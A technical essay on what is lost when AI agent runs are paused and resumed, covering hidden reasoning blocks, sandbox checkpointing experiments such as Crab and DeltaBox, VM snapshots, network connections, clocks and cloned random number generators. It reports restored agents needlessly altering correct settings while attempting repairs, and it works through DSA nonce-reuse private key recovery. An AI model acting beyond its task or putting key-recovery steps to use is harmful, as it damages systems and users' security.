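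Changing earlier text can also invalidate blocks that the developer did save. On several recent Claude models, the API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each thinking block are the same as when the model produced it. If a harness adds today's date to the top of the prompt when it resumes a job, every block after the date fails the check. The same problem occurs when the harness inserts reminders and later removes them, or when homemade compaction keeps recent turns word for word. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says that retrying the request doesn't help, and that fixing the code doesn't either if the saved history already contains the edit. The developer has to remove the affected blocks by hand or let the API drop them.

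The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. OpenAI introduced a comparable rule with GPT-6.2, but its API removes the reasoning and lets the request go through. Rewriting an old tool result triggers the removal, but deleting a whole item doesn't by itself. The API also removes the reasoning if the developer labels the end user in one request and omits the label in the next, which could easily happen when a separate recovery program resumes the job.

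A different model may be unable to use the blocks. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* gives the example of a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. Opus can't read Fable's blocks, so the API leaves them out without an error and Opus answers without that reasoning. If the conversation returns to Fable, Fable can use its old reasoning again, as long as the developer kept the blocks. Fable 5.1 can also read Opus's blocks on Anthropic's own API. OpenAI likewise preserves reasoning when a conversation moves to a more capable model in the same family, and removes it when the conversation moves to a less capable model or another family.

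For a history from a model that has no signatures, Google provides a dummy value that makes the API skip its signature check. The API then accepts the request, but the dummy value supplies no reasoning. So if a job moves to a different company's model, anything the first model worked out only in its hidden reasoning is lost, even though that model put it into words.

Whether a block can be used may also depend on the account. On four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a block and any accounts linked to it can use that block. This restriction keeps a leaked transcript from exposing any private information in the reasoning, which nobody would notice when inspecting the transcript. Anthropic may also leave out a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing. A developer's backup may therefore stop working because of the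 account, even if the backup itself is intact.

Technical faults can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that on January 23, signatures from one cloud platform could fail on another. Anthropic fixed the problem for new requests within hours, but warned that responses from an eight-hour window might still cause errors if a developer sent them to a different platform. An intermediary can't necessarily repair such problems. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API, tells developers to pass Claude's thinking blocks back unchanged.

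### What a resumed agent loses

The companies describe the effects of losing reasoning but give no benchmark scores. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, and that after a move to an unlinked account the next response may be slower and longer, as after a compaction. This suggests that the model often works things out again, but it doesn't show how often the model reaches the same conclusion. A good test would take many half-finished jobs, resume each one several times with and without its reasoning, and compare success rates as well as token use and response time.

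Some simple probability shows what could go wrong. Write v for the text that the developer can read, r for the hidden reasoning, and y for what the agent does next. The uninterrupted agent acts with probability P(y | v, r), and an agent restored without the reasoning acts with probability P(y | v). If the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, then

P(y | v) = Σᵣ P(r | v) · P(y | v, r)

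This is an average over everything the agent might have been thinking, given what it visibly did. Suppose an agent with this visible history would have noticed the invoice template in 30% of runs. If it noticed, it mentions the template in the email 90% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. The original agent had noticed, so it had a 90% chance of mentioning it. The restored agent has a chance of

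0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

or about 31%. Real models needn't be this consistent, and an agent that opens the shop's files again may notice the template after all. But losing reasoning is more serious than losing random draws, because the reasoning consists of tokens that affect what the agent is likely to do next.

The restored agent in this example fails the exact and statistical standards. It still meets the task standard as far as the user's request goes, because the price page is correct and the colleague gets an email. However, the colleague may not find out that the invoices are wrong.

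### Whether replaying the tokens restores the state

Ronacher writes that a developer can replay the tokens and recover the text, but "you won't restore the exact derived state the model had built". The remark describes a model running on the developer's own machine, with no provider hiding anything. It is true there only in a narrow sense, because if the KV cache was never altered, a replay rebuilds it except for rounding differences, which suitable kernels can remove. Ronacher concedes most of this by calling the state "derived", and acknowledges that the essay's account probably misses some subtleties.

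The rest of the essay supports a stronger version of the claim. Let x be the full sequence of tokens and C(x) the cache that the model computes from it. A developer who has only the readable text v can replay only v, which gives C(v). That cache has no entries for the hidden reasoning, and its entries for the later text differ from those in C(x). In the original run, the tokens of the edit command attended to the plan about the invoice template, which is missing from the replay. More precise arithmetic wouldn't recover C(x), because the computation would still start from v.

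These two problems call for different remedies, but a developer can't tell from a resumed agent's behavior alone which one changed it. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs can now report in the response which reasoning they dropped, and OpenAI's also gives a reason, such as an edited history or a change of model. If nothing is missing, rounding and new random draws become more likely explanations, though the provider may also have changed its template or the model it serves under the same name.

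### Who is able to save the whole context

Hidden reasoning is still part of the context, and the provider's server has every token of it each time the model runs. Hiding it therefore doesn't refute the claim that the context is a complete record of the model's state. If the provider saved those tokens, it could restore the agent to the statistical standard, just as the owner of an open model could. The readable transcript is a separate record, which can be incomplete even when the context is complete.

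A developer who saves the encrypted blocks, along with the instructions, tools, settings and unedited messages, has a usable backup but can't read the blocks. The provider can rebuild the context from this backup as long as it offers a compatible model, accepts the account and can still decrypt the blocks. That is probably enough for a job that pauses over a weekend. An archive meant to last ten years would need those conditions to hold the whole time, and these guides contain no promise that they will.

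As in a planned handover between models, the developer can reduce this dependence by having the agent write down its decisions and open questions before a pause. In the price-page job, one line about the invoice template would be enough. The developer should ask for the state of the work rather than the reasoning itself, because several current Claude models may refuse requests to put their internal reasoning in the answer.

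## Crashing agents in the middle of terminal tasks

Even a complete context, including hidden reasoning, contains only a description of the machine the agent has been working on. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can recover from a crash using that description. Their main test used Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents do by running commands on a Linux machine. Each task has an instruction, a container to work in, tests that check the result, and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

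### The fifty-task experiment

The researchers took 50 random tasks that an agent using the iFlow-ROME model had completed in an undisturbed run. They crashed each run once, at a random point, and continued it in three ways:

- With the conversation only, the agent kept its chat history but got a fresh sandbox.
- With the conversation and files, it also got back the file system, but nothing that had been in the sandbox's memory.
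- With a restart, it began the whole task again.

They tried each method in a replay, where a script ran the recorded commands regardless of the results, and in a live test, where the model chose each command itself.

| How the run continued | Success in replay | Success with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restart | 100%, in 1.81 times the time | 100%, in 1.55 times the time |

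The times are medians relative to an undisturbed run. A crash at a random point wastes half a run on average, so a restart should take about 1.5 times as long, plus the time to set up a new sandbox.

A model samples its tokens, so a new attempt at a task could fail by chance. But all 50 live restarts succeeded, so chance probably explains few of the failures after the other two kinds of recovery. Most of them must come from the lost state.

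Most hosted agent platforms save only the conversation by default, according to Wu and colleagues, and some agents lose even that. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) tested eight agent frameworks by telling an agent a code, ending its process, and asking for the code in a new process. Six could restore the conversation, but developers don't always set this up. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph. Of the 265 that need to keep conversations or other state between requests, 37.4% lose that state when the process restarts.

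### What the restored agents were missing

Some Terminal-Bench tasks mostly involve starting a program and keeping it running. Examples in Harbor's *terminal-bench-sample* include configure-git-webserver and qemu-startup. In qemu-startup, the agent has to boot a small Linux system in QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer, so that connecting to port 6665 returns a login prompt. If the sandbox crashes after that, restoring the files brings back the disk image QEMU started from but not the running QEMU process, so nothing answers on port 6665 and the task fails.

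Variables in a running interpreter disappear in the same way. Suppose an agent opens a Python session, spends ten minutes loading and cleaning a table of measurements, and keeps the result in a variable called data. The transcript contains the commands and a message that 40,000 rows remain. After a crash, the original file is still on the restored disk, but a new Python session doesn't have the variable, so the next command that uses it returns an error.

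Installed packages are easier to save because they are files. An agent that keeps only its conversation loses them, so a program that worked before the crash may fail because a library is missing. A snapshot of the whole file system restores them, but one of the project folder alone usually doesn't, because package managers often install software in system folders.

### Why a live model helped in one case and hurt in the other

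When only the conversation was restored, the replay succeeded on 3 of the 50 tasks. The script tried to compile or edit files that no longer existed and could not react to the errors. The live model succeeded on 14. It could read a message such as "no such file" and redo the missing work, and its context still contained the commands that had worked the first time.

When the files were restored as well, the script succeeded 24 times and the live model 17, reversing the earlier order. If the crashes came at the same points in both tests, the script succeeded by carrying on in at least seven tasks where the model failed. The sample is small, so chance could account for part of this gap. The difference between 3 and 14 successes without the files restored is clearer.

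According to Wu and colleagues, the agent may notice that something is missing and disturb the run further by trying to fix it. For example, an agent might have used a test server to work out an answer and only need to write it to a file. The server is gone after the restore, but the script doesn't need it and writes the file. A live agent might check the server first, find that it has stopped, and start reinstalling software or changing settings that were correct.

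Repairs of this kind can go badly even without a crash. Wu and colleagues analyzed a successful run of qemu-startup in which Claude Opus 4.6 spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing its own earlier attempts. For about three minutes, a QEMU process that the agent couldn't kill occupied port 6665.

An agent can also fail by repairing too little. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that another agent had declared finished but that still failed hidden tests. The new agent received the original request and the restored code or machine, including live processes, but not the earlier conversation. GPT-6-Sol solved 71.4% of the selected Terminal-Bench tasks from a clean machine and 36.5% from an inherited one. In the code repository tasks, the agents always inspected the inherited changes and never discarded them to start over. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of the failed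 runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start.

This situation differs from a crash because the inherited work was faulty and the agents had no transcript. But it suggests that agents tend to accept the state they find. An agent whose transcript shows that a server started successfully has even more reason to assume the server is running, and may submit its work without checking.

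Anthropic's managed agents rely on the model to repair a lost container, which seems reasonable for a simple test server. But in this experiment, the live agents met the task standard in only about a third of cases, even with all their files. That result comes from one model, and the stronger models now available may repair more.

### What a command reveals about its effects

In the replay, each restart reran every recorded command, and all 50 tasks succeeded. The commands in the transcript were therefore enough to rebuild the machine, much as the text is enough to rebuild a KV cache. Li and colleagues prepared their Terminal-Bench machines the same way, by replaying recorded terminal sessions in fresh containers. They then saved the containers with their live processes and checked that they were usable.

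Rerunning the commands works only if they have the same effects the second time. A command that installs the latest version of a library may install a different version next week, and one that downloads a web page may get a different page. Rerunning everything also takes as long as the tools took originally. To resume faster, the operator has to save the effects of the commands, but the transcript doesn't show which commands had effects worth saving.

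Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench runs that Wu and colleagues recorded. A command such as "python script.py" might change a hundred files, start a server that keeps running, or just print a number. A command's syntax rarely shows its effects. Of 12,483 shell commands, 5.3% redirected output, usually a sign that a file will change, and 1.0% explicitly started something in the background. Another 16.2% passed output from one program to another, which doesn't in itself change anything. About 70% had none of these features.

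Even a command that seems only to read can change the sandbox. When the agent in the price-page job loads the page from its test server, the server may count the visit, store a session in memory and add a line to its log, but the transcript contains only the text of the page. A tool that watches the operating system would record the changes, but not why the agent made the request or when its turn ended. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring agents, describes this gap between tools that record what an agent intends and tools that record what its programs do.

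An operator could avoid the problem by saving everything after every turn (one reply from the model and the tool use that follows), but most of those saves would be unnecessary. In the three sets of runs that Wu and colleagues examined, 87%, 75% and 70% of turns produced nothing that a recovery would need, or about 82% of roughly 21,000 turns overall. Many turns only list a folder or read a file. *DeltaBox* (2026), another checkpointing system, likewise treats commands such as grep and cat as read-only, so it can rerun them instead of saving a new checkpoint.

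### How Crab decides what to save

Crab is a program that runs on the host, the physical machine that contains the sandboxes. All requests from the agent to the language model pass through it. When the agent sends a request, its tools have normally finished, so Crab treats the request as the end of a turn. It then does the following:

1. It forwards the request to the model without delay.
2. It checks what has changed in the sandbox since the last checkpoint.
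3. It saves nothing, the files, the processes, or both, depending on what has changed.
4. If the model replies before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds the reply back until it is.

The last step prevents the agent from running new commands before the state from the previous turn is saved. It rarely causes a delay, because models usually take longer to reply than Crab takes to save the state. With 64 sandboxes on one host, 95% of tasks lost at most 0.44% of their running time.

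Crab uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system, to record when a program in the sandbox creates, deletes, renames or writes to a file. It also checks whether the sandbox has gained or lost a process. For processes that stay alive, it checks whether they have written to memory, using marks that Linux keeps on each block. Crab ignores processes that start and end within the same turn, because nothing of them remains to be saved. If it counted them, nearly every turn would appear to change something, since a shell starts a short-lived process for most commands.

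In the price-page job, Crab would save nothing after the agent reads the file, and would save only the files after the agent changes the tax rate. Once the test server is running, Crab would save both the files and the processes. If the agent then edits the page again and the server does nothing in the meantime, Crab would save the new files and combine them with the existing copy of the server. Each checkpoint thus contains the latest files and the latest processes, even if Crab saved them at different times.

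Files are much faster to save than processes. A file snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds in the researchers' tests. Saving a process means copying its memory, and saving 64 processes of 1 GB each at the same time took 47 seconds, compared with a median turn of 3.34 seconds. Saving a whole virtual machine captures both files and processes, but with E2B each save added more than four seconds.

Wu and colleagues checked the detector against 2,063 hand-labeled turns. It found all 99 turns in which processes had changed and all 575 in which files had changed. It also reported file changes in 34 turns that had none, typically because a program had written a file and then deleted it. These errors only cause unnecessary snapshots. Missing a change would be worse, and the true miss rate for process changes could still be up to about 3%, since only 99 turns contained them.

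### When the agent and its sandbox are out of step

Some agents, such as Claude Code, run their harness inside the sandbox. The harness changes its own memory at every turn, so Crab leaves it out of the check to avoid saving processes every time. After a restore, the harness may therefore be a turn or more behind the files.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which one command writes "a" to a file and the next adds "b". Suppose the restored file contains "ab", but the harness is back at the point before the second command. If it continued from there, it would add another "b", and the file would contain "abb". Crab prevents this by keeping a log of all requests and replies. Until the harness has caught up with the files, Crab answers its repeated requests from the log instead of running the commands again.

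If the harness runs outside the sandbox, a sandbox crash can leave it waiting for a command that will never finish. Crab restores the last checkpoint and runs the command again. This is safe for the files because restoring the checkpoint removes whatever the unfinished command had written. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, instead deletes the interrupted tool call from the saved transcript, so that the model doesn't receive a request without a result. If the command had already changed files that survived the crash, the agent would resume with no record of having run it.

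### The main results

For their main evaluation, Wu and colleagues used three agents, each with 100 tasks it could solve without a crash. These runs are separate from the fifty-task experiment. All were replays with one crash per task and no live model.

| What the restore brought back | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
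| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Everything Crab saved | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On SWE-bench, agents fix reported bugs in software projects. The grade depends on the final change to the code, and the agents rarely started programs that had to keep running, so restoring files and conversation was enough. It wasn't enough on Terminal-Bench, although few turns there changed a live process. iFlow CLI had only 99 such turns in 100 tasks, but a single server that starts early and has to run until the end makes most later crashes fatal. Claude Code had about twelve such turns per task, which fits its lower success with files alone.

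Crab's perfect scores show that its checkpoints preserved what the recorded commands needed. They don't directly show how a live agent would do, but one with the same conversation, files and processes would have little to repair, so it should be about as likely to succeed as an uninterrupted agent. This supports the strong claim that the tokens and the state of the tools are together enough to continue, at least for tasks that stay inside the sandbox. The popular claim that the context alone is enough fails in about nine out of ten of these replays.

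Runs with Crab took at most 1.9% longer than undisturbed runs without checkpoints. Restarting took up to 1.67 times as long. Saving everything after every turn also recovered every task, but with 96 sandboxes on one host, Claude Code's runs took 3.78 times as long because the sandboxes competed for the same disks. With 16 sandboxes there was no measurable slowdown, so someone who runs a few agents on a large machine can save everything and do without Crab's detector.

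KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested the reverse case, in which the files survive and the conversation doesn't. They interrupted an agent on SWE-bench tasks and had another agent continue with the same files. When a Qwen model took over from another run of the same model with the earlier transcript, it solved 52.5% of the cases and needed a median of 41 actions and tool results. Without the transcript, it solved 46.4% and needed a median of 99. So on coding tasks, a new agent can work out much of a lost conversation from the files, though this takes extra work, while an agent that has lost the files has to produce them again.

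### Shutting down only when no live process matters

TenonAgent shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory. It never saves a live process, so it shuts down a sandbox only when no later action needs a process running there. When a shutdown seems possible, its controller stops sending new commands and uses fixed rules, not a language model, to check whether a shutdown is safe. It then copies the designated folders to durable storage and writes a record of how to rebuild the sandbox. It destroys the sandbox only if all these steps succeed.

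*TenonAgent* reports tests with live agents based on two Qwen3.8 models. The system could have safely shut down the sandbox after 93.4% of actions on SWE-bench and after all actions on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. It made about 397 shutdowns per SWE-bench experiment, and shutting down and rebuilding the sandbox took about two seconds each time. The agents solved about as many tasks with the system as without it.

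These figures agree with Crab's result that files are enough on SWE-bench. The tests didn't include Terminal-Bench, where the share of safe shutdowns would probably be lower. The rule also covers only shutdowns that the controller chooses. If the host crashes while a test server is running, TenonAgent has no copy of the server to restore, whereas Crab does.

### Saving what the agent has registered

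The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a third approach in Inspect, its software for evaluating AI systems. An evaluation can run for days, so Inspect can save each run at intervals, by default after every 500,000 tokens. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the history of the run, selected folders in the sandbox, and any state the agent's code has registered. Inspect's built-in agents register their messages and other state automatically, but developers of custom agents have to register each variable the resumed run will need. If they forget to register a counter of failed attempts, for example, it restarts from its initial value after a crash.

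In the sandbox, Inspect saves only the user's home folder unless the evaluator lists others. After a crash, it creates a new container, runs the task's setup script and copies the saved folders into it. The script reinstalls its own software, but software that the agent installed in a system folder is lost. Inspect never saves folders named .cache. If a saved folder contains certain special files, such as a named pipe (a file through which two programs exchange data), the run can't resume.

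In Crab's terms, an Inspect checkpoint contains the conversation and some or all of the files. Inspect saves both at the same turn boundary, so they match each other. Running programs, open connections and the contents of memory are lost, and UK AISI states that the agent "is responsible for tolerating this".

For an evaluation, a poor recovery can distort the result as well as waste time. Suppose a model would solve half of a set of terminal tasks, 10% of the runs crash, and the resumed agents succeed on only 34% of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, as in the live test with files. The measured success rate is then

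0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.34) = 0.467

or 46.7% instead of 50%. The error would be larger if difficult tasks crashed more often, for example because they use more memory. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the scores of resumed and uninterrupted runs, or by restarting crashed runs from the beginning.

### What coding agents leave out

Many coding agents let the user go back to an earlier point in a session. These features mainly exist to undo mistakes, so whatever they don't restore usually stays as it is now rather than disappearing. According to Anthropic, rewinding in Claude Code restores files that Claude changed with its editing tools, but not files that it changed with shell commands. It also doesn't undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), edits that the user makes in another program, or changes to files that are links to other files. The equivalent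 feature in Anthropic's toolkit for developers also doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, such as "sed -i", which is commonly used to replace text in a file (*Rewind file changes with checkpointing*).

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to raise every price in the shop by 5%, and the agent does so with a shell command. The user then rewinds to reword the request. Because Claude Code tracked no file edits, it offers to restore only the conversation, and the user accepts and sends the new wording. The files still contain the raised prices, but the agent's context has no record of the change, so the agent raises them again. The prices end up 10.25% higher than they were originally.

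Other products draw the boundary elsewhere:

- Google's *Checkpointing* describes a feature of Gemini CLI that restores all project files and the conversation. It then proposes again the tool call that the agent was about to make. The feature is off by default.
- Tabnine warns that shell commands don't trigger a checkpoint in its coding agent, although restoring an earlier checkpoint reverts all file changes. It creates no checkpoints when the user lets the agent run tools without approval, which is when mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed.
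- Docker restores files in its agent but leaves the messages alone, which can cause the same mismatch as restoring only the files in Cline.
- Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* has the widest boundary of these. Its checkpoints include the project files, the conversation and connected databases.

The lost state can also include other agents. Claude Code can run a team in which a lead agent gives work to teammates, each with its own context. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that resuming or rewinding a session doesn't restore teammates that ran in the same process as the lead. The lead's conversation still contains their names and assignments, so the lead may message agents that no longer exist. Anything a teammate had worked out but not reported or written to a file is also lost.

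## Saving the whole virtual machine while its connections are open

A snapshot of a whole virtual machine is the most complete record of a single machine. It includes most of what these coding agents don't save, including running programs such as the test server. But programs in the sandbox may be exchanging data with other computers, and the snapshot contains only one end of each connection. Restoring it can also cause trouble by bringing back old values that should have changed, such as the time or the state of a random number generator.

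### From a running machine to files and back

E2B runs its sandboxes on Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for small virtual machines. Firecracker imitates the hardware of a computer, and an operating system called the guest runs on it. Firecracker's documentation describes the following steps:

1. Firecracker pauses the virtual processors, so nothing in the guest can change.
2. It writes the guest's memory to a file. This includes the guest's kernel (the core of its operating system) and the variables of every running program.
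3. It writes the state of the processors and the imitated devices to a second file.
4. The operator copies the virtual disks, because Firecracker leaves these to its users.
5. To restore the machine, a new Firecracker process loads the two files and opens the disks. It reads each piece of memory only when the guest first needs it, which makes loading fast.
6. The operator resumes the processors, and each program continues with its next instruction.

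The Python session that had spent ten minutes cleaning a table would therefore still have its variable. According to E2B's documentation, pausing a sandbox takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory and resuming it takes about one second. E2B keeps a paused sandbox until the user deletes it. However, if an automatic pause can't save the memory for about two minutes because the host is still busy with an earlier snapshot, E2B saves only the files, and the sandbox reboots when it resumes.

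CRIU ("checkpoint/restore in userspace") is a Linux tool that saves processes instead of a whole machine. It writes the state of a process and its descendants to a set of files, then creates equivalent processes from them, possibly on another computer. It doesn't copy the kernel, so it has to recreate whatever the old kernel held for those processes, such as their open files. According to CRIU's *What can change after C/R*, a process's start time, socket identifiers and various usage counters can change, and software that depends on any of these may break.

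### Checkpoints in eleven milliseconds

An agent that tries many approaches to a problem may return to earlier states hundreds of times, so a pause of several seconds is too long. *DeltaBox* describes a sandbox that takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 1.86 milliseconds on average to return to one. On the same coding workload, a self-hosted copy of E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to return. Like Crab, DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's reply, so saving causes no delay.

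DeltaBox is fast because it copies very little. In the runs the researchers examined, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox keeps the files in a stack of layers, and only the top one is writable. At a checkpoint, it makes that layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. To go back to a checkpoint, it switches to the earlier stack.

To save the memory, DeltaBox has the agent's process create a copy of itself, which stays frozen. The two processes share memory until one writes to it, and Linux then copies the affected part. A restore creates a new process from the frozen copy in the same way. This works only for a process with a single thread and no child processes still running. Otherwise, DeltaBox uses an image that CRIU saves in the background. In tests where the frozen copy was gone, restoring from such an image took 9.29 milliseconds.

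Files and memory have to come from the same moment, or the agent could end up like a Cline user who has restored only the files. DeltaBox therefore takes checkpoints only between the agent's actions. A checkpoint becomes available only once both the files and memory are in place. During a restore, the new process gets no commands until its files have been switched too.

DeltaBox achieves this speed with a checkpoint that covers less than E2B's. It rolls back the task's files and the agent's processes, but not the guest's kernel or files elsewhere in the virtual machine. It also keeps the connection to the language model in a separate process outside the checkpoint. That process can keep receiving a reply while DeltaBox saves or replaces the agent, so the connection stays open and doesn't need to be restored.

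### A connection restored after an hour

Suppose the agent in the price-page job starts a program that compares the shop's prices with a database on another server. The program logs in at 14:00, gets a token valid for 30 minutes, and opens a TCP connection. At 14:10 the operator takes a snapshot and shuts the sandbox down, then restores the snapshot at 15:10.

Each end of a TCP connection numbers the bytes it sends so the other end can put them in order and detect gaps. Suppose the program has sent 5,000 bytes and received 80,000, counting from zero for simplicity. The snapshot contains both numbers. If neither side sends anything during the hour, the numbers still match the server's at 15:10, and the program's next byte has the number the database server expects.

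They may not match if the database was in the middle of a reply. For example, it might have sent another 2,000 bytes just after the sandbox stopped. The sandbox can't acknowledge them, so the server's operating system resends them at growing intervals. With its default settings, Linux stops after roughly 15 minutes and closes the connection. If the restored program sends a byte after that, the server replies with a reset, which the program receives as an error. An idle connection can last much longer, but many databases close idle sessions, and firewalls often drop their records of idle connections.

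The numbers can also be wrong because the original sandbox kept running after the snapshot. If it sent 3,000 more bytes, the database expects byte 8,000 next. A restored copy that starts again at 5,000 reuses numbers for bytes the database has already received, so the database's operating system discards the data as a repeat. CRIU's manual calls leaving the original running "pretty dangerous" because the original may change its connections or delete files that the restored copy needs.

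CRIU can repair one end of a connection. CRIU's *TCP connection* explains that Linux has a special mode in which a program can set the state of a socket (its end of a connection) directly, without sending anything over the network. CRIU uses this mode to restore

- the sequence numbers in both directions;
- the data waiting in the socket's two queues, incoming and outgoing;
- the options that the two ends agreed on when they connected, such as the largest packet size;
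- the timestamp counter, which must not run backwards.

Between saving and restoring, a firewall rule has to discard everything the other end sends, or the kernel will receive packets for a socket that doesn't exist and reply with a reset. The restored process also needs the same IP address. If these conditions hold, the only effect at the other end is "a kind of lag", according to CRIU's manual. Netdev's *Server Migration with TCP_REPAIR* announces a demonstration in which a container moves to another host and its remote login session stays connected.

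This is good enough for moving a process between two machines in a few seconds. It can't make the database wait an hour, because CRIU doesn't control that server. When nobody intends to keep the connections, CRIU can restore them as closed, so that programs get an error at once and can reconnect.

Firecracker doesn't guarantee that connections survive, and E2B disconnects all clients when it pauses a sandbox. According to E2B's page on snapshots, even taking a snapshot of a sandbox that keeps running drops its active connections. If the harness has started a long test run in the sandbox and is reading the output as it appears, the snapshot cuts the stream while the tests continue, and some of their output may never reach the agent's context. Having the tests also write their output to a file avoids this.

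### Clocks that stop and jump

Suppose the database connection has survived the hour. The program sends its next request with the token, which expired at 14:30, so the database rejects the request. Even a program that checks the expiry time first would not renew the token, because Firecracker restores the guest with its clock continuing from the moment of the snapshot. The program's clock shows 14:10, so the token seems to have 20 minutes left.

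After a restore, the guest has to correct its clock, which jumps from 14:10 to 15:10 in one step. Any program that was timing something by that clock measures an extra hour, so a two-second test may appear to have taken 3,602 seconds and fail for being too slow. Leaving the clock wrong can be worse. *UAPI.13 VMClock*, the UAPI Group's specification for a virtual clock device, points out that wrong timestamps can corrupt data in databases that rely on them to keep transactions consistent. With such a device, the guest can immediately read the correct time from the host and discard its old calibration.

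Leases also depend on time. A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, and the record of who holds it is usually on another machine. Suppose the agent needs a 60-second lease from a central server to publish the price page, and the snapshot is taken with 40 seconds left. If the agent is restored an hour later, its clock still shows 40 seconds left. By then a colleague's agent may hold the lease, and both would publish. The restored agent should check with the lease server before it writes anything. A safer design gives each new lease a higher number and has the web server reject any write with an older number, which works even if the agent doesn't check.

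File locks raise the same problem within one computer. CRIU can't detect whether a process outside the snapshot also uses a lock, so by default it won't save a process that holds one. The user can override this, but doing so is safe only if every process that uses the lock is in the snapshot.

### State inside the hardware

Firecracker can save the state of the devices in its virtual machines because it imitates them in software, so their state is ordinary data in its own memory. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed*, however, explains that a program may have loaded state into a physical device, and that there is no general way to get this state out. For most kinds of hardware, CRIU therefore will not save a process that uses the device directly.

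Graphics cards are the most important case for agents. Suppose an agent has spent three hours training a small model, and the model's weights are in the card's memory. A copy of the computer's main memory contains the training program but not the weights. CRIU now has plugins for NVIDIA and AMD cards that first copy the card's memory into main memory, but each needs support from the manufacturer's driver. A simpler way for an agent to protect this work is to have the training program write the weights to a file every few minutes, so that a crash loses only a few minutes of work.

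CRIU checks whether the new machine's processor has the features that the saved program was using, and refuses to restore the program if they are missing. The document also gives the example of a program with a window on the screen, which keeps part of its state in the display server, a separate process. Saving the program alone would leave that part behind.

### What reconnecting brings back

Programs can re-establish much of what a snapshot misses. If a restore interrupts a software package download, the program can reconnect and start it again. *DeltaBox* treats requests to the language model the same way, since the server doesn't need a record of earlier ones. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, which covers Amazon's own Firecracker service, notes that AWS's software libraries usually reconnect automatically. The agent may then never notice the interruption.

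But reconnecting doesn't always restore what the other end stored for the old connection. Suppose the price-checking program had built a temporary table of 40,000 products in the database. Databases normally delete such tables when the connection closes, so even if the program logs in again within a second, the table will be gone. The program's memory, which the snapshot restored perfectly, will still record that the table exists. The database will also have cancelled any changes the program hadn't committed.

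| What the snapshot missed | How to get it back | Which standards fail |
|---|---|---|
| A download connection | Connect and download again | None if a library does this unnoticed; exact and statistical if the agent receives an error |
| A valid login | Log in again | As above; also task if a person has to approve the login and isn't available |
| A temporary database table | Rerun the commands that built it | Exact and statistical if the agent receives an error; also task if the source data is gone |
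| The current time | Correct the clock | Exact and statistical once the agent reads a different time; also task if a deadline has passed |
| A lease that another agent now holds | Wait for it and ask again | Exact and statistical once the agent has to wait; also task if it writes without asking |
| Weights in a graphics card's memory | Load a saved file or train again | Exact and statistical if the agent has to redo work; also task if there is no time for that |

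The table compares the restored agent with one that was never paused. The remedies work only if the agent, or the software it uses, detects the problem. An agent that receives an error message knows to reconnect. But a stale clock or an expired lease produces no error by itself, so the agent can go on working with false information.

### Two machines with the same random numbers

A snapshot also saves the state of any random number generator in a program's memory. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning*, a guide for users of that encryption library, notes that this is harmless if only one copy ever continues. But if two machines start from one snapshot, or someone restores a machine that has drawn random numbers since the snapshot, the same numbers can be drawn twice. This is dangerous because programs in the sandbox use random numbers for passwords, identifiers and encryption keys. The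 model's sampler usually runs on another server and isn't affected.

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that attackers could exploit this in popular software. At the time, a browser opening an encrypted connection usually chose a random secret and sent it to the website, encrypted with the site's public key. Both sides derived their session keys from this secret. Ristenpart and Yilek loaded a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and visited one of two websites after each restore. In all three trials, Firefox sent both websites the same secret, so the operator of one site could have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. Moving the mouse far enough before the visit prevented this, because Firefox mixed mouse movements into its random number generator.

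The attack on web servers was more serious, because it revealed a long-term key. A server using the DSA signature method signs a message with hash H by choosing a random number k and computing

s = (H + x · r) / k (mod q)

where x is the server's private key, r is a public number that depends on k, and q is a public prime. If the server uses the same k for two messages, r is the same too, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

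k = (H₁ − H₂) / (s₁ − s₂) (mod q)

x = (s₁ · k − H₁) / r (mod q)

Anyone who has both signatures can calculate the key and impersonate the server. DSA has largely gone out of use, but the same calculation works for ECDSA, its widely used successor.

Apache, the web server Ristenpart and Yilek tested, added data to its random number generator before each connection. By default, it added the time, the process number and part of the program's memory. After a restore, all three could be the same as before. Ristenpart and Yilek restored each setup five times and compared every pair of runs. With VirtualBox, both runs in all ten pairs used the same random number in the signature, even with clock synchronization on, because the guest accepted connections before it had corrected its clock. With VMware, this happened in zero to six of the ten pairs, depending on the settings.

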